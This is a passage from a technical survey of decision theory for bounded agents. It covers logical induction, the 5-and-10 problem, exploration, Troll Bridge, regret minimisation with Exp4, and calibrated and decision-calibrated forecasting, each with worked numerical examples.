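Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof that no computable method can have three desirable properties at once: it is coherent in the limit, even in a weak sense; it is not dogmatic about unproved claims; and it approaches certainty that a true generalisation holds for every number as it sees more and more instances. Their inductor lacks the third property.

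### A Dutch book with limited bookmakers

The logical induction criterion weakens the classical ban on Dutch books in three ways. It applies only to bookmakers that run in polynomial time. A bookmaker's gain counts only as a possibility until the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which the bookmaker loses. And a finite loss does not violate the criterion, even if the agent could easily have avoided it.

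Hacking limited the bookmaker's knowledge to what the agent knows, whereas logical induction limits the trader's computing time, so a trader may have information that the agent lacks. One program on the list has the correct value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi built in, and another has the wrong value. If the agent's price is 50 cents, the first program can risk $10 on 20 tickets and gain $10 when the deductive process settles the digit. The price then moves to the correct value, and the program can win nothing more from that digit. No finite program can have the answers to an endless series of such questions built in.

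Logical induction also helps with programs that are right by luck. Under bounded optimality, if we judge programs by one mathematical question, the best one may just print the right answer. Under logical induction, programs that print either answer can trade, but one success does not make the agent's prices irrational. The prices are irrational only if a program can keep succeeding without risking more and more money.

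Over time, the agent stops making bets that an efficient strategy could keep exploiting, though it can still lose on questions that are hard to answer. The classical axioms could not explain the difference between beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 and beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5. Here, the difference is how easily someone can keep winning bets against the agent.

### No guarantee for any particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor would remain one if every price were set to zero on day 23. The logical induction criterion therefore does not constrain what an agent believes on any given day.

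No computable deadline exists by which an inductor's prices for theorems in general must come close to a dollar. Suppose we could compute, for each sentence and margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching both for a proof and for a price that is outside some margin after that margin's deadline. One search must succeed, because a sentence with no proof has a limiting price below a dollar, so its price will eventually be outside some margin after the deadline. We could therefore decide what is provable, which is impossible for a theory that can describe arbitrary computations.

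Any computable method that ends up certain of exactly the theorems has this problem, not just logical induction. A stronger objection is that the criterion also gives no useful bound for easy patterns. It guarantees that the agent will eventually assign good probabilities to claims about a simple program's outputs, but not that it will do so within a billion days.

The logical induction algorithm looks impractical for real agents. If it lists programs in order of length, a trader whose program is 1,000 bits long cannot join until after about day 10³⁰¹. Capping the traders' budgets can alone require checking every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences traded, and 100 independent sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. The agent is bounded in the sense that its algorithm is computable, but the algorithm uses far more computing time than the traders that cannot exploit it.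 It also has no method for deciding which questions deserve more thought.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. Listing the traders in a better order might bring useful ones in early. But the criterion can't be used to choose an order, since every order satisfies it in the end. If a practical version did well, much of its success would be due to the choice of traders.

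The theory is still useful as an account of what reasonable uncertainty about mathematics could be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces it in a discussion of FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot treats every statement as either proved within its time limit or not. Logical induction offers a way to assign something like a probability to statements not yet proved or disproved.

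### Bets that nobody places

The traders in the algorithm are subroutines, and no money changes hands. This avoids several problems with measuring belief by betting, because the traders are not cautious with money, do not dislike gambling and do not value money more in some outcomes than in others. A ticket also has a definite value in each plausible world, even if nobody ever settles it.

But perfectly accurate prices can count as exploitable, because the definition includes gains in worlds that are merely plausible. Suppose an agent somehow knew in advance that every output of the slow program was 0, 1 or 2, and priced the claim about each output at exactly a dollar. A trader could sell one ticket on a new claim each day. It would never make or lose any money, because every claim is true. Yet if the proofs fell further and further behind, there would be plausible worlds in which more and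 more of the unproved claims were false. The trader's holdings would be worth more and more in those worlds, so by the definition it would exploit the agent's prices.

A logical inductor avoids this by letting its price approach a dollar slowly, so that the trader's small losses on each ticket add up. The verdict is defensible, since an agent without a proof arguably shouldn't be certain. But it means that "exploitation" here includes both taking the agent's money and winnings that a trader might have made, if the theorems proved so far don't rule them out.

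The criterion is a behavioural constraint in the sense that it depends on the record of an agent's estimates, not on their consistency on any one day. It does not constrain anything else the agent does, so an agent whose prices satisfy it could still turn down every good bet that a real person offered.

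## Why good probabilities do not settle what to do

An agent can have very good beliefs and still end up always taking the worse of two options. Garrabrant (2017) showed this in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* for an agent whose probabilities satisfy the logical induction criterion. Before each choice, the agent uses these probabilities to calculate its expected utility given each action, then takes the action with the highest figure.

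### The 5-and-10 problem

Each day an agent takes either $5, which has a utility of 0.5, or $10, which has a utility of 1. The agent's program compares its expected utility conditional on taking the $5 with its expected utility conditional on taking the $10. It takes the $5 if the first is higher, and the $10 otherwise.

Conditional expectations come from the prices of conditional bets, which are refunded if the condition is false. Traders can build such bets from ordinary tickets. Suppose a ticket paying $1 on "the agent's utility is 1", conditional on the agent taking the $10, costs 20 cents. A trader can build it by buying a $1 ticket on "the agent takes the $10 and its utility is 1" and a fifth of a $1 ticket on "the agent does not take the $10", which together cost 20 cents. If the agent takes the $5, the fifth of a ticket pays 20 cents, refunding the trader.

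Now suppose that one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market. Every day it bets that the agent's utility will be 0.5 if it takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices of these bets much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are called off because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader therefore loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

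A trader who knows better cannot profit from this. It can buy conditional tickets on the $10 for almost nothing, but the agent never takes the $10, so the trader gets its money back every day. Garrabrant's market is therefore still a logical inductor. Most of the agent's beliefs are also accurate. It is confident that it will take the $5 and that its utility will be 0.5, and it is right about both. It is wrong only about what would happen if it took the $10, and that mistake keeps it from ever taking it. People can get stuck in the same way, as when someone who is sure they would hate oysters never orders them and so never finds out.

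Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment on Garrabrant's post that the problem in this example can be fixed. The agent can prove "if I take the $10, my utility is 1" from the rule that defines its utility. An inductor that obeys propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved would choose correctly. Eisenstat regards the example as an illustration of a harder case, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions yield and has to generalise from experience, which it doesn't have for actions it never takes.

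Another commenter suggested giving money to new traders who bet on every action, so that the market always gives each action some chance. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing, because it loses money only if the agent takes the $10. Eisenstat also granted that a rich, hostile trader is a worst case, which theorists use because the ordinary behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse.

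Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a scheme that avoids conditional bets. Traders receive a possible action as input and predict what would happen if the agent took it. But the market can score only their predictions about the action the agent takes, so a false prediction about the untaken $10 again goes unpenalised. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", which are false conclusions about untaken actions.

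Agents that act on proofs can also reach such conclusions. In logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever I do not take the $10. An agent that finds a proof of this sentence will take the $5, which makes the sentence true. The usual remedy is the *chicken rule*, which has the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. If its logic is sound, an agent that follows this rule will never prove that it will not take an action.

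### Forced exploration

Exploration means choosing an option that looks worse now to learn what results it gives. Garrabrant considers forcing the agent to explore by a rule much like the chicken rule. The agent takes any action whose probability, according to its own prices, is below ε, a small number such as 1%. Otherwise it compares conditional expectations as before.

If the market gives the $5 a probability close to 1, the agent explores by taking the $10. The market cannot learn to predict when this will happen, because the agent would stop exploring if the market gave the $10 a probability above 1%. Whenever the agent explores, the bets about the $10 count and the rich trader loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

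Here this lowers the agent's average utility only slightly, from 1 to 0.995 when ε is 1%. But an agent that makes many decisions may have some options it should never try. If one option is fatal and the agent has a 1% chance of taking it at each decision, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an exploring agent would eventually press.

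Some posts that followed *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* looked at "density-zero exploration", in which the agent explores ever more rarely. If it explores on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it has explored 100 times by day 10,000, or on 1% of days, and this share keeps shrinking. The average loss from exploring therefore approaches zero, but the agent still presses the button.

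Garrabrant sees a larger problem: the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. The same action may have different results depending on the reason, especially if someone is trying to predict the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent gets 5 or 10 points for its action, plus 100 times the probability that its own market gave to its taking the 5. It would get about 5 + 99 = 104 points a day if it almost always took the 5, but about 10 + 1 = 11 if it almost always took the 10.

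The exploring agent ends up taking the 10. While it mostly takes the 5, an exploratory 10 earns 10 + 99 = 109 points instead of 104. While it mostly takes the 10, an exploratory 5 earns 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 11. The 10 looks 5 points better in both cases because the market price doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to explore. By exploring, the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, but not what would happen if it took that action habitually.

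This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a small sum on the table. Some people would take the small sum as well, since the prediction has already been made. They will think the exploring agent is right to take the 10, because it earns 5 more points on any given day by doing so. But the agent still collects only 11 points a day, when another habit would earn it 104.

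Something similar happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to copy the agent's move. The opponent cannot foresee an exploratory defection, so the agent gains from it and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection, but the agent treats that prediction as independent of its own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Garrabrant's post as their reason for not basing a theory of choice on a logical inductor's probabilities. They think randomising over actions would solve the problem, but they don't want to require rational agents to do it.

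### Choosing as if one had not yet calculated

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor is far more powerful than the agent and can foresee when the agent will explore. Suppose a fair coin sets a bit to 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit when it acts, but the predictor does not. The agent chooses to take either 5 or 10 points. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to 100 points, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken the 5 *if the bit had been 0*.

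| Policy | Points if the bit is 0 | Points if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 if the bit is 0, the 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The last policy is the best, but an agent that knows the bit has no reason to follow it. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus and the 10 is better. If the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0, so the 10 is better again. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 almost every time. Before it knew the bit, it would have wanted to commit to taking the 5 if the bit was 0. Garrabrant considers it a bad sign for a decision theory if agents who use it would rather use another.

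Similar situations arise outside this contrived set-up. Someone who refuses to comment on any rumour, true or false, accepts a small social disadvantage when they have nothing to hide so that refusing reveals nothing when they do. A poker player who never bluffs loses less on weak hands but wins less on strong ones, because the other players fold.

Updateless decision theory handles the coin by having the agent choose a policy using its prior, the degrees of belief it had before it learned the bit. If the bit is instead a digit of pi that the agent has calculated, the agent would have to choose as if it had not done the calculation, while still using everything else it has learned, including what it knows about the predictor. A Bayesian's prior covers every combination of things the agent might learn, so the agent can go back to it. A logical inductor has only its prices from earlier days,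 and the criterion allows the prices on any particular day to be absurd. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updateless choice with uncertainty about logic, and Demski still listed this as an open problem in 2021.

### An offer that depends on who is choosing

For at least one choice, there cannot be a logically omniscient agent, which we might expect to avoid these failures because it would know the reward from every option. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this choice and call it the Simplified Adversarial Offer, after a problem in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). That article argues against causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about.

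In the simplified version, the agent is a program that chooses between two options:

- a₀ pays ½ for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, chooses a₀. Otherwise it pays 0.

Suppose the program is deterministic, always chooses the option that pays more, and knows every logical truth, including what it will choose. If it chooses a₀, then it knows that a₁ would pay 1, so it chooses a₁ instead. If it chooses a₁, then it knows that a₁ pays 0, so it chooses a₀ instead. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no program can satisfy all three assumptions.

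No agent receives the reward of 1, because a₁ is worth 1 only to an agent that does not take it. But a theory that compares the rewards an agent's options would give has to assign a value to a₁ even for an agent that takes a₀. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by leaving the rewards of untaken options undefined. They admit that the example is extreme, but point out that in games, too, each player reasons about what the other will do and may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

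The contradiction disappears if the agent does not know what it will choose. If its degree of belief that it will choose a₀ is 0.8, then a₁ seems to be worth 0.8, and it should lean towards a₁. If that degree of belief is 0.3, it should lean towards a₀. Brian Skyrms describes deliberation as a process in which an agent repeatedly raises its degree of belief that it will choose whichever options currently look better than average. In this case the agent's degree of belief that it will choose a₀ would settle at ½, where both options seem to be worth ½. But the agent must still choose, and if it chose each option half the time, it would average only ¼, since a₁ always pays 0 when taken.

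### Beliefs about one's own acts

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have degrees of belief about a choice while making it. In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn called it absurd to suppose that anyone has "subjective probabilities for things which are under his control". Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. James Joyce and Hájek disagree. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek thinks there is nothing wrong with being fairly confident, but not certain, that one will order the red wine.

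Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from the prices an agent would pay for bets on its own choice. Suppose option a is worth 10 units of utility to the agent and option b is worth 5. Someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 unit if it chooses a. At any price below 1, the agent does best to buy the ticket and choose a. At 0.99, for example, this gives it 10.01 in total. If the price it would pay measures its degree of belief, it must be certain that it will choose a. Levi also holds that an agent can only deliberate between options that it regards as serious possibilities. If it is certain that it will choose a, then b is not one of its options, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

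Levi argues that degrees of belief about one's own options could exist but would be useless for working out the expected value of those options. He does not claim that they are incoherent. Spohn similarly argued that an agent chooses the act it likes most, regardless of how probable that act is. Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that an agent unsure whether it will choose an act might be wary of betting that it will. Levi replied that an agent with such doubts does not control the choice, and so is not deliberating about it.

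Hájek rejects inferring an agent's beliefs from its betting prices, because a bet on one's own act changes how appealing the act is. He also denies that a rational agent must be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is certain, it may not yet know which option is rational and may be deliberating to find out. An ideally rational agent that saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about, but for bounded agents this seems to be the best reply. Their own choice is the result of a calculation they have not finished, so they can be unsure of it just as they can be unsure of a remote digit of pi.

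Forbidding degrees of belief about one's own pending choice would also rule out many others. In one of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no degree of belief about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry. In another, someone is weighing two job offers when one university adds $10,000 to the salary. They would naturally think they are now more likely to take that job, even though they are still deciding. Hájek borrows from Joyce the point that deliberators have evidence about their choice that onlookers lack, namely their own volition.

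In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2018) argue that much of the disagreement is about terminology or depends on which model is used. In *Deliberation and Prediction: It's Complicated* (2016), Katia Vavova agrees with Hájek that some of the arguments fail, but thinks he overlooks the most plausible version of the view. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the related claim that even full information about an agent and its situation may not be enough to predict a free choice.

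To calculate the expected utility of an action, the agents in this section weight the utility of each possible state by P(state and action)/P(action). This ratio is undefined if an agent has no degree of belief about whether it will take the action, or is certain that it will not. The chicken rule and forced exploration both keep P(action) above zero.

### Demski's bookmaker

An agent's *counterfactual* expectation for an action is the utility it thinks it would get by taking that action. Its *conditional* expectation is the utility it expects given that it does take the action. Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that the two should be equal, because a bookmaker can exploit any difference.

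In one version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $1. The large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresees that the agent will leave the small box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent is undecided and gives each choice a probability of ½. If it reasons causally, it treats the contents of the large box as fixed, so its counterfactual expectation is ½ × $10 = $5 for taking only the large box and $6 for taking both. But because the predictor is always right, its conditional expectation is $10 for taking only the large box and $1 for taking both.

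Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a bet for $1. The bet pays the contents of the large box minus $5 if the agent takes only that box, and nothing if it takes both. Judged in advance by the conditional expectation, the bet is worth ½ × ($10 − $5) = $2.50, so the agent buys it. As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 50 cents. If the agent takes both boxes, the bet is worthless. If it takes only the large box, the bet still seems worthless, because the agent's counterfactual reasoning now leads it to expect $5 in the box. The agent should therefore sell in either case, for a net loss of 50 cents.

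The bookmaker knows nothing the agent does not, and the agent learns nothing between the two offers. But the most the agent can lose is proportional to the probability it gave the action, as Demski notes in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. If the agent gave only a 1% probability to leaving the small box, a similar bet would be worth just under 10 cents to it.

The argument fails if the probability is zero. A defender of causal decision theory can say that an agent who follows the theory knows it will take both boxes. The agent then expects $1 from taking both by either calculation, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Demski answers that real agents are rarely certain what they will do, and that a decision theory should give them good advice too.

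The argument also assumes that the agent controls what it does. Suppose it always chooses the left-hand path and goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Because that damage would be a disaster, its conditional expectation for going right is terrible, though it may sensibly think that going right on purpose would be only slightly worse than going left. The ray might still strike after the agent chooses left, so a bet on what happens if it goes right keeps some value, and the agent need not sell the bet back at a low price.

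The argument also does not help with the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that is certain to take the $5 will not pay for a bet on what happens if it takes the $10. The mistake in this problem is the agent's conditional expectation for the $10, so a counterfactual expectation that agreed with it would also be wrong.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, with results due to Eisenstat, gives a reason not to choose by conditional expectations. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

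In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It follows a form of the chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and it stays put if it gives staying put a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

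Let S be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I can prove S, and that I cross.
2. Since I am certain of what I can prove, I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying put. So I did not cross because it looked better.
3. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blew up the bridge and I got −10.
4. Therefore, if I can prove S, then S is true.

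By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S. So the agent proves that crossing would be a disaster, and it does not cross.

Crossing would have been safe, provided the agent's logic is consistent. The agent cannot prove that it is, so some caution would be reasonable, but the agent is not weighing that risk. It would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, however unlikely it thought an inconsistency was.

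A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that the reasoning is sane, since crossing would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Demski replies that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a fool would make it. Otherwise the player's reasoning might be circular, because the move they avoid for looking foolish may look that way only because they would avoid it.

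Exploration does not help if the troll also counts it as a bad reason to cross. According to Demski, a logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. Demski does not give the proof for this case, and a commenter doubted whether Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Learners that do not reason logically can avoid this problem more easily, because if they start out confident that crossing is good, they cross and keep being right.

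Demski calls this a catch-22, because agents without the chicken rule can reject good actions due to spurious proofs, and agents with it can fail to cross the bridge.

Demski's preferred solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is for the agent to choose by counterfactual expectations that it does not derive from its conditional ones. Suppose its counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10, and would still be 10 if it could prove S. Then step 2 fails, because the agent might have crossed for the good reason that crossing looked better. The proof of S then fails too, so the conditional expectation can also be 10. With the two expectations equal, the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. They would differ only if the agent had proved S.

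Demski has not worked out a theory that makes the two expectations agree in this way, and one obstacle is that it is unclear how an agent would learn the right counterfactual expectations. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the $1 and $10 boxes, and traders who hold the causal view that the contents of the large box are fixed have most of the market's wealth. One day the agent takes only the large box and gets $10. The market's prices then imply that it would have got $11 by taking both. A trader who had correctly bet that taking both would yield $1 loses money, and because the agent did not take both, no outcome corrects the price.

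Demski suggests instead using a new kind of conditional bet that a proof such as that of S would not affect. The trader who bet on $1 would then get its money back. But refunds also let the rich trader keep betting that the $10 was worthless, so Demski expects the agent would probably still need the chicken rule.

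## Regret and calibration as standards for a learner

An agent that always takes the $5 may have accurate beliefs about everything it observes. Its earnings are still evidence of a mistake, because the simple strategy of always taking the $10 would have earned $5 more every day.

An agent's regret relative to a strategy is the reward the strategy would have earned in the same rounds, minus the reward the agent earned. An agent is *Hannan consistent* if its average regret per round approaches zero, or falls below it, relative to every strategy in a chosen hypothesis class. The class might contain a hundred rules of thumb, or every program up to a certain length. The standard is named after James Hannan, who proved in 1957 that a player in a repeated game can meet it. Foster and Vohra's *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem* surveys decisions of this kind, which the agent must make without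 any knowledge, even probabilistic, of the state of the world. The standard therefore does not use degrees of belief.

### Estimating what other strategies would have earned

Oesterheld and colleagues point to an algorithm called Exp4, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002. In every round, each of N strategies recommends one of K options, and the agent sees only the reward of the option it takes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Exp4 gives every strategy a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps:

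1. For each option, add up the weights of the strategies that recommend it, and turn the totals into probabilities.
2. With a small probability γ, ignore these probabilities and pick any option at random. Otherwise draw an option according to them.
3. Estimate the reward of the chosen option by dividing the reward received by the overall probability of choosing that option. Count the estimate for every other option as zero.
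4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(γx/K), where x is the estimate for the option it recommended.

The estimates are correct on average. If an option gives a reward of 0.6 and the agent chooses it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 6 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. A strategy can therefore gain weight for the reward it would have produced, even if the agent rarely follows it.

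With a suitable γ, the expected regret over T rounds relative to the best of the N strategies is at most 2.63√(TK ln N). The proof assumes that one of the strategies picks options at random. With 2 options and 100 strategies, the bound is about 800 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.08 per round. Over a million rounds, it falls to 0.008 per round. Comparing the agent with 10,000 strategies instead of 100 raises the bound by only about 40%.

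The random picks stop the agent from getting stuck on the $5, but they would also eventually make it press Demski's button that destroys the world. The disaster adds little to the agent's regret, because regret compares strategies on the rounds the agent actually faces. Once the agent has pressed the button, no strategy could earn anything, so later rounds add no regret.

### A coin that the environment cannot see

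In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a₀ pays ½ for certain, and a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that takes a₀ gets ½ but would have got 1 from a₁. If it takes a₁, it gets 0 but would have got ½ from a₀. Its regret is therefore ½ in every round relative to a strategy that always does the opposite.

The agent fails even if the hypothesis class contains only "always a₀" and "always a₁". If it takes a₀ in a fraction q of rounds, its average regret is (1 − q)/2 relative to "always a₀" and q/2 relative to "always a₁". At least one of these regrets is ¼ or more, however long the agent learns.

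Randomising helps if the offer cannot depend on the outcome of the agent's randomisation. Suppose a₁ pays 1 if a separate run of the program, with fresh random numbers, chooses a₀. If the program chooses a₀ with probability p, then a₁ pays p on average. The agent's expected regret is (1 − p)(½ − p) relative to "always a₀" and p(p − ½) relative to "always a₁". These add up to 2(p − ½)², so the agent can be Hannan consistent only if p is close to ½ in nearly all rounds.

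At p = ½ the agent has no regret and earns ½ per round. If it chose a₀ with probability ¾, it would earn ¾ × ½ + ¼ × ¾ = 0.5625, but its regret relative to always choosing a₁ would be 0.1875. To meet the standard of no regret, the agent therefore has to accept less reward than it could earn.

### When less regret means less reward

The conflict is much worse in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Oesterheld and colleagues describe. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option A. Option A pays ¼ + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is ¼ + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4, and its regret relative to always choosing B is p²/4.

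| Probability of choosing A | A pays | B pays | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that always chooses A earns the most but has the most regret, while one that never chooses A earns the least and has no regret. A Hannan-consistent agent must almost stop choosing A, so it eventually earns about ¼ per round. Exp4 would learn to do this because B pays more than A whenever the two payoffs differ, even though each shift towards B lowers both payoffs.

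Measuring the shortfall as a ratio does not help. When p is 1, the better option yields 4/3 of what the agent earns, and when p is 0, the two are equal. If we change the example so that B yields the same as A, every agent has zero regret, whether it earns ¼ or ¾.

A causal decision theorist may accept the verdict, since B is never worse than A in any round. Others can reply that environments like this are special. Regret is a benchmark minus the agent's reward, so if the benchmark does not depend on how the agent chooses, lowering regret is the same as raising reward. This holds when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, because the weather does not depend on how likely they are to carry one. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that all their problem cases refer to the agent's own choice, and that artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently in practice. To predict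 such an agent's choice, an adversary would need its code, the exact state of its random number generator and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream.

They still think it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such situations being rare. The reply seems adequate for umbrellas and lotteries, but is less convincing for games. An agent can hide each choice by flipping a private coin, but an opponent who knows the agent's program may still know its probabilities, and the payoffs in the table depend only on those. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners that minimise regret converge to defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues instead propose a criterion that uses only the rewards an agent obtains.

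### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Even when the environment does not react to the agent's choices, doing as well as the best fixed strategy can be too weak a standard. Suppose a commuter takes route A on 50 days and route B on another 50, and each trip takes 30 minutes. On the A days, route B would have taken 60 minutes and route C only 20. On the B days, A and C would each have taken 60. No single route would have been faster over all 100 days, yet the commuter could have saved 500 minutes by taking C whenever they took A.

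An agent's *swap regret* is the most it could have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with a particular alternative. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into an efficient one with low swap regret. The method also works when the agent sees only the result of the action it takes.

An agent can also avoid swap regret by relying on someone else's calibrated forecasts. Forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, on 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and so on. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50%. The forecast is 60% on 30 days and 90% on 10 days, so the agent carries the umbrella on all 40. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 18 + 9 = 27 of those days, or 67.5%. This is a weighted average of the two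 forecasts, which are both above 50%, so it must be above 50% too. Leaving the umbrella at home on all 40 days would therefore have been worse.

The argument works for any number of actions and outcomes. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so if an action is best for each of several forecasts, it is also best for any average of them. Calibration ensures that the actual frequencies on the days when the agent took an action are an average of forecasts for which that action was best.

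Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, apply calibration to games. If each of two players makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and chooses the best reply, the record of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, an umpire privately recommends a move to each player, and neither can gain by systematically replacing one recommended move with another. Drivers who obey a traffic light are an example. The players don't need an umpire, because their shared history can coordinate their moves. They may not need forecasts either. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes players who reach the same set of equilibria by adjusting their moves at random, guided by measures of regret.

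Calibrated players can still do badly if the way they break ties changes from round to round. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Foster and Vohra imagine that both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, and both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, so the same player wins every round. The other would have won every round by swapping heads and tails. The theorem therefore requires players to break ties the same way each time. Each player would then always respond to a 50% forecast with the same move, so the forecasts would stop being calibrated.

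David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic rule can guarantee calibration either. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. Foster and Vohra prove that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated whatever its opponent does. As with regret, the opponent must not be able to see the result of the randomisation in advance.

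However, calibration does not help with options A and B. If the forecasts of both options' payoffs are correct, the agent will prefer B whenever the payoffs differ, and it will receive ¼ per round with no swap regret.

### Forecasts that suit the decision

Full calibration becomes very demanding when there are many possible outcomes. A diagnosis over seven skin conditions consists of seven probabilities, and too few patients may receive any particular combination to check whether the forecast is right. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, point out that a hospital choosing whether to treat needs much less, because the only differences between forecasts that matter are those that could change its decision.

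Suppose a forecaster says 60% on ten days, of which eight are rainy, and 80% on another ten, of which six are rainy. The forecasts are not calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% carries it on all 20 days, and the average forecast over those days, 70%, equals the proportion that are rainy. This person can trust the forecasts, but someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 70% would choose wrongly on both kinds of day.

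A forecaster is *decision-calibrated* for a set of decision makers if each can correctly calculate, from the forecasts alone, the average loss from using their own decision rule or any other rule in the set. No other rule in the set would then give them a lower average loss. Zhao and colleagues show how to correct a forecaster so that it is decision-calibrated for all decision makers with at most a fixed number of actions. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

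Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that classified images of skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. A hospital that trusted the original forecasts would generally have had much greater losses than it expected. After the correction, the expected and actual losses almost matched. These losses are averages over patients, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating them as guarantees for individual patients.

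Forecasts can score well for accuracy and still leave some agents worse off than if they had ignored the forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an event happens on half of all days. A forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time on both kinds of day. Its average squared error is 0.2, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Suppose an agent must bet each day. A bet that the event will happen wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while a bet that it won't happen wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. The agent earns an average of 0.3 per day by following the forecasts, but 0.4 by always betting that the event will happen.

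Calibrated forecasts cannot mislead an agent in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between −1 and 1, the agent's regret relative to the best fixed action is at most four times the total calibration error. But an agent can also have low regret when forecasts are badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster who should say 50% every day adds or subtracts a different tiny amount each time, always in the direction of what then happens. No two forecasts are the same, so each one has an observed frequency of 0% or 100%, and the calibration error is enormous even though no agent is much worse off.

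Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define the *U-calibration error* as the highest regret of any agent with utilities in this range. Their randomised forecaster keeps this error to the order of √T over T rounds. No forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error that grows more slowly than about T^0.528.

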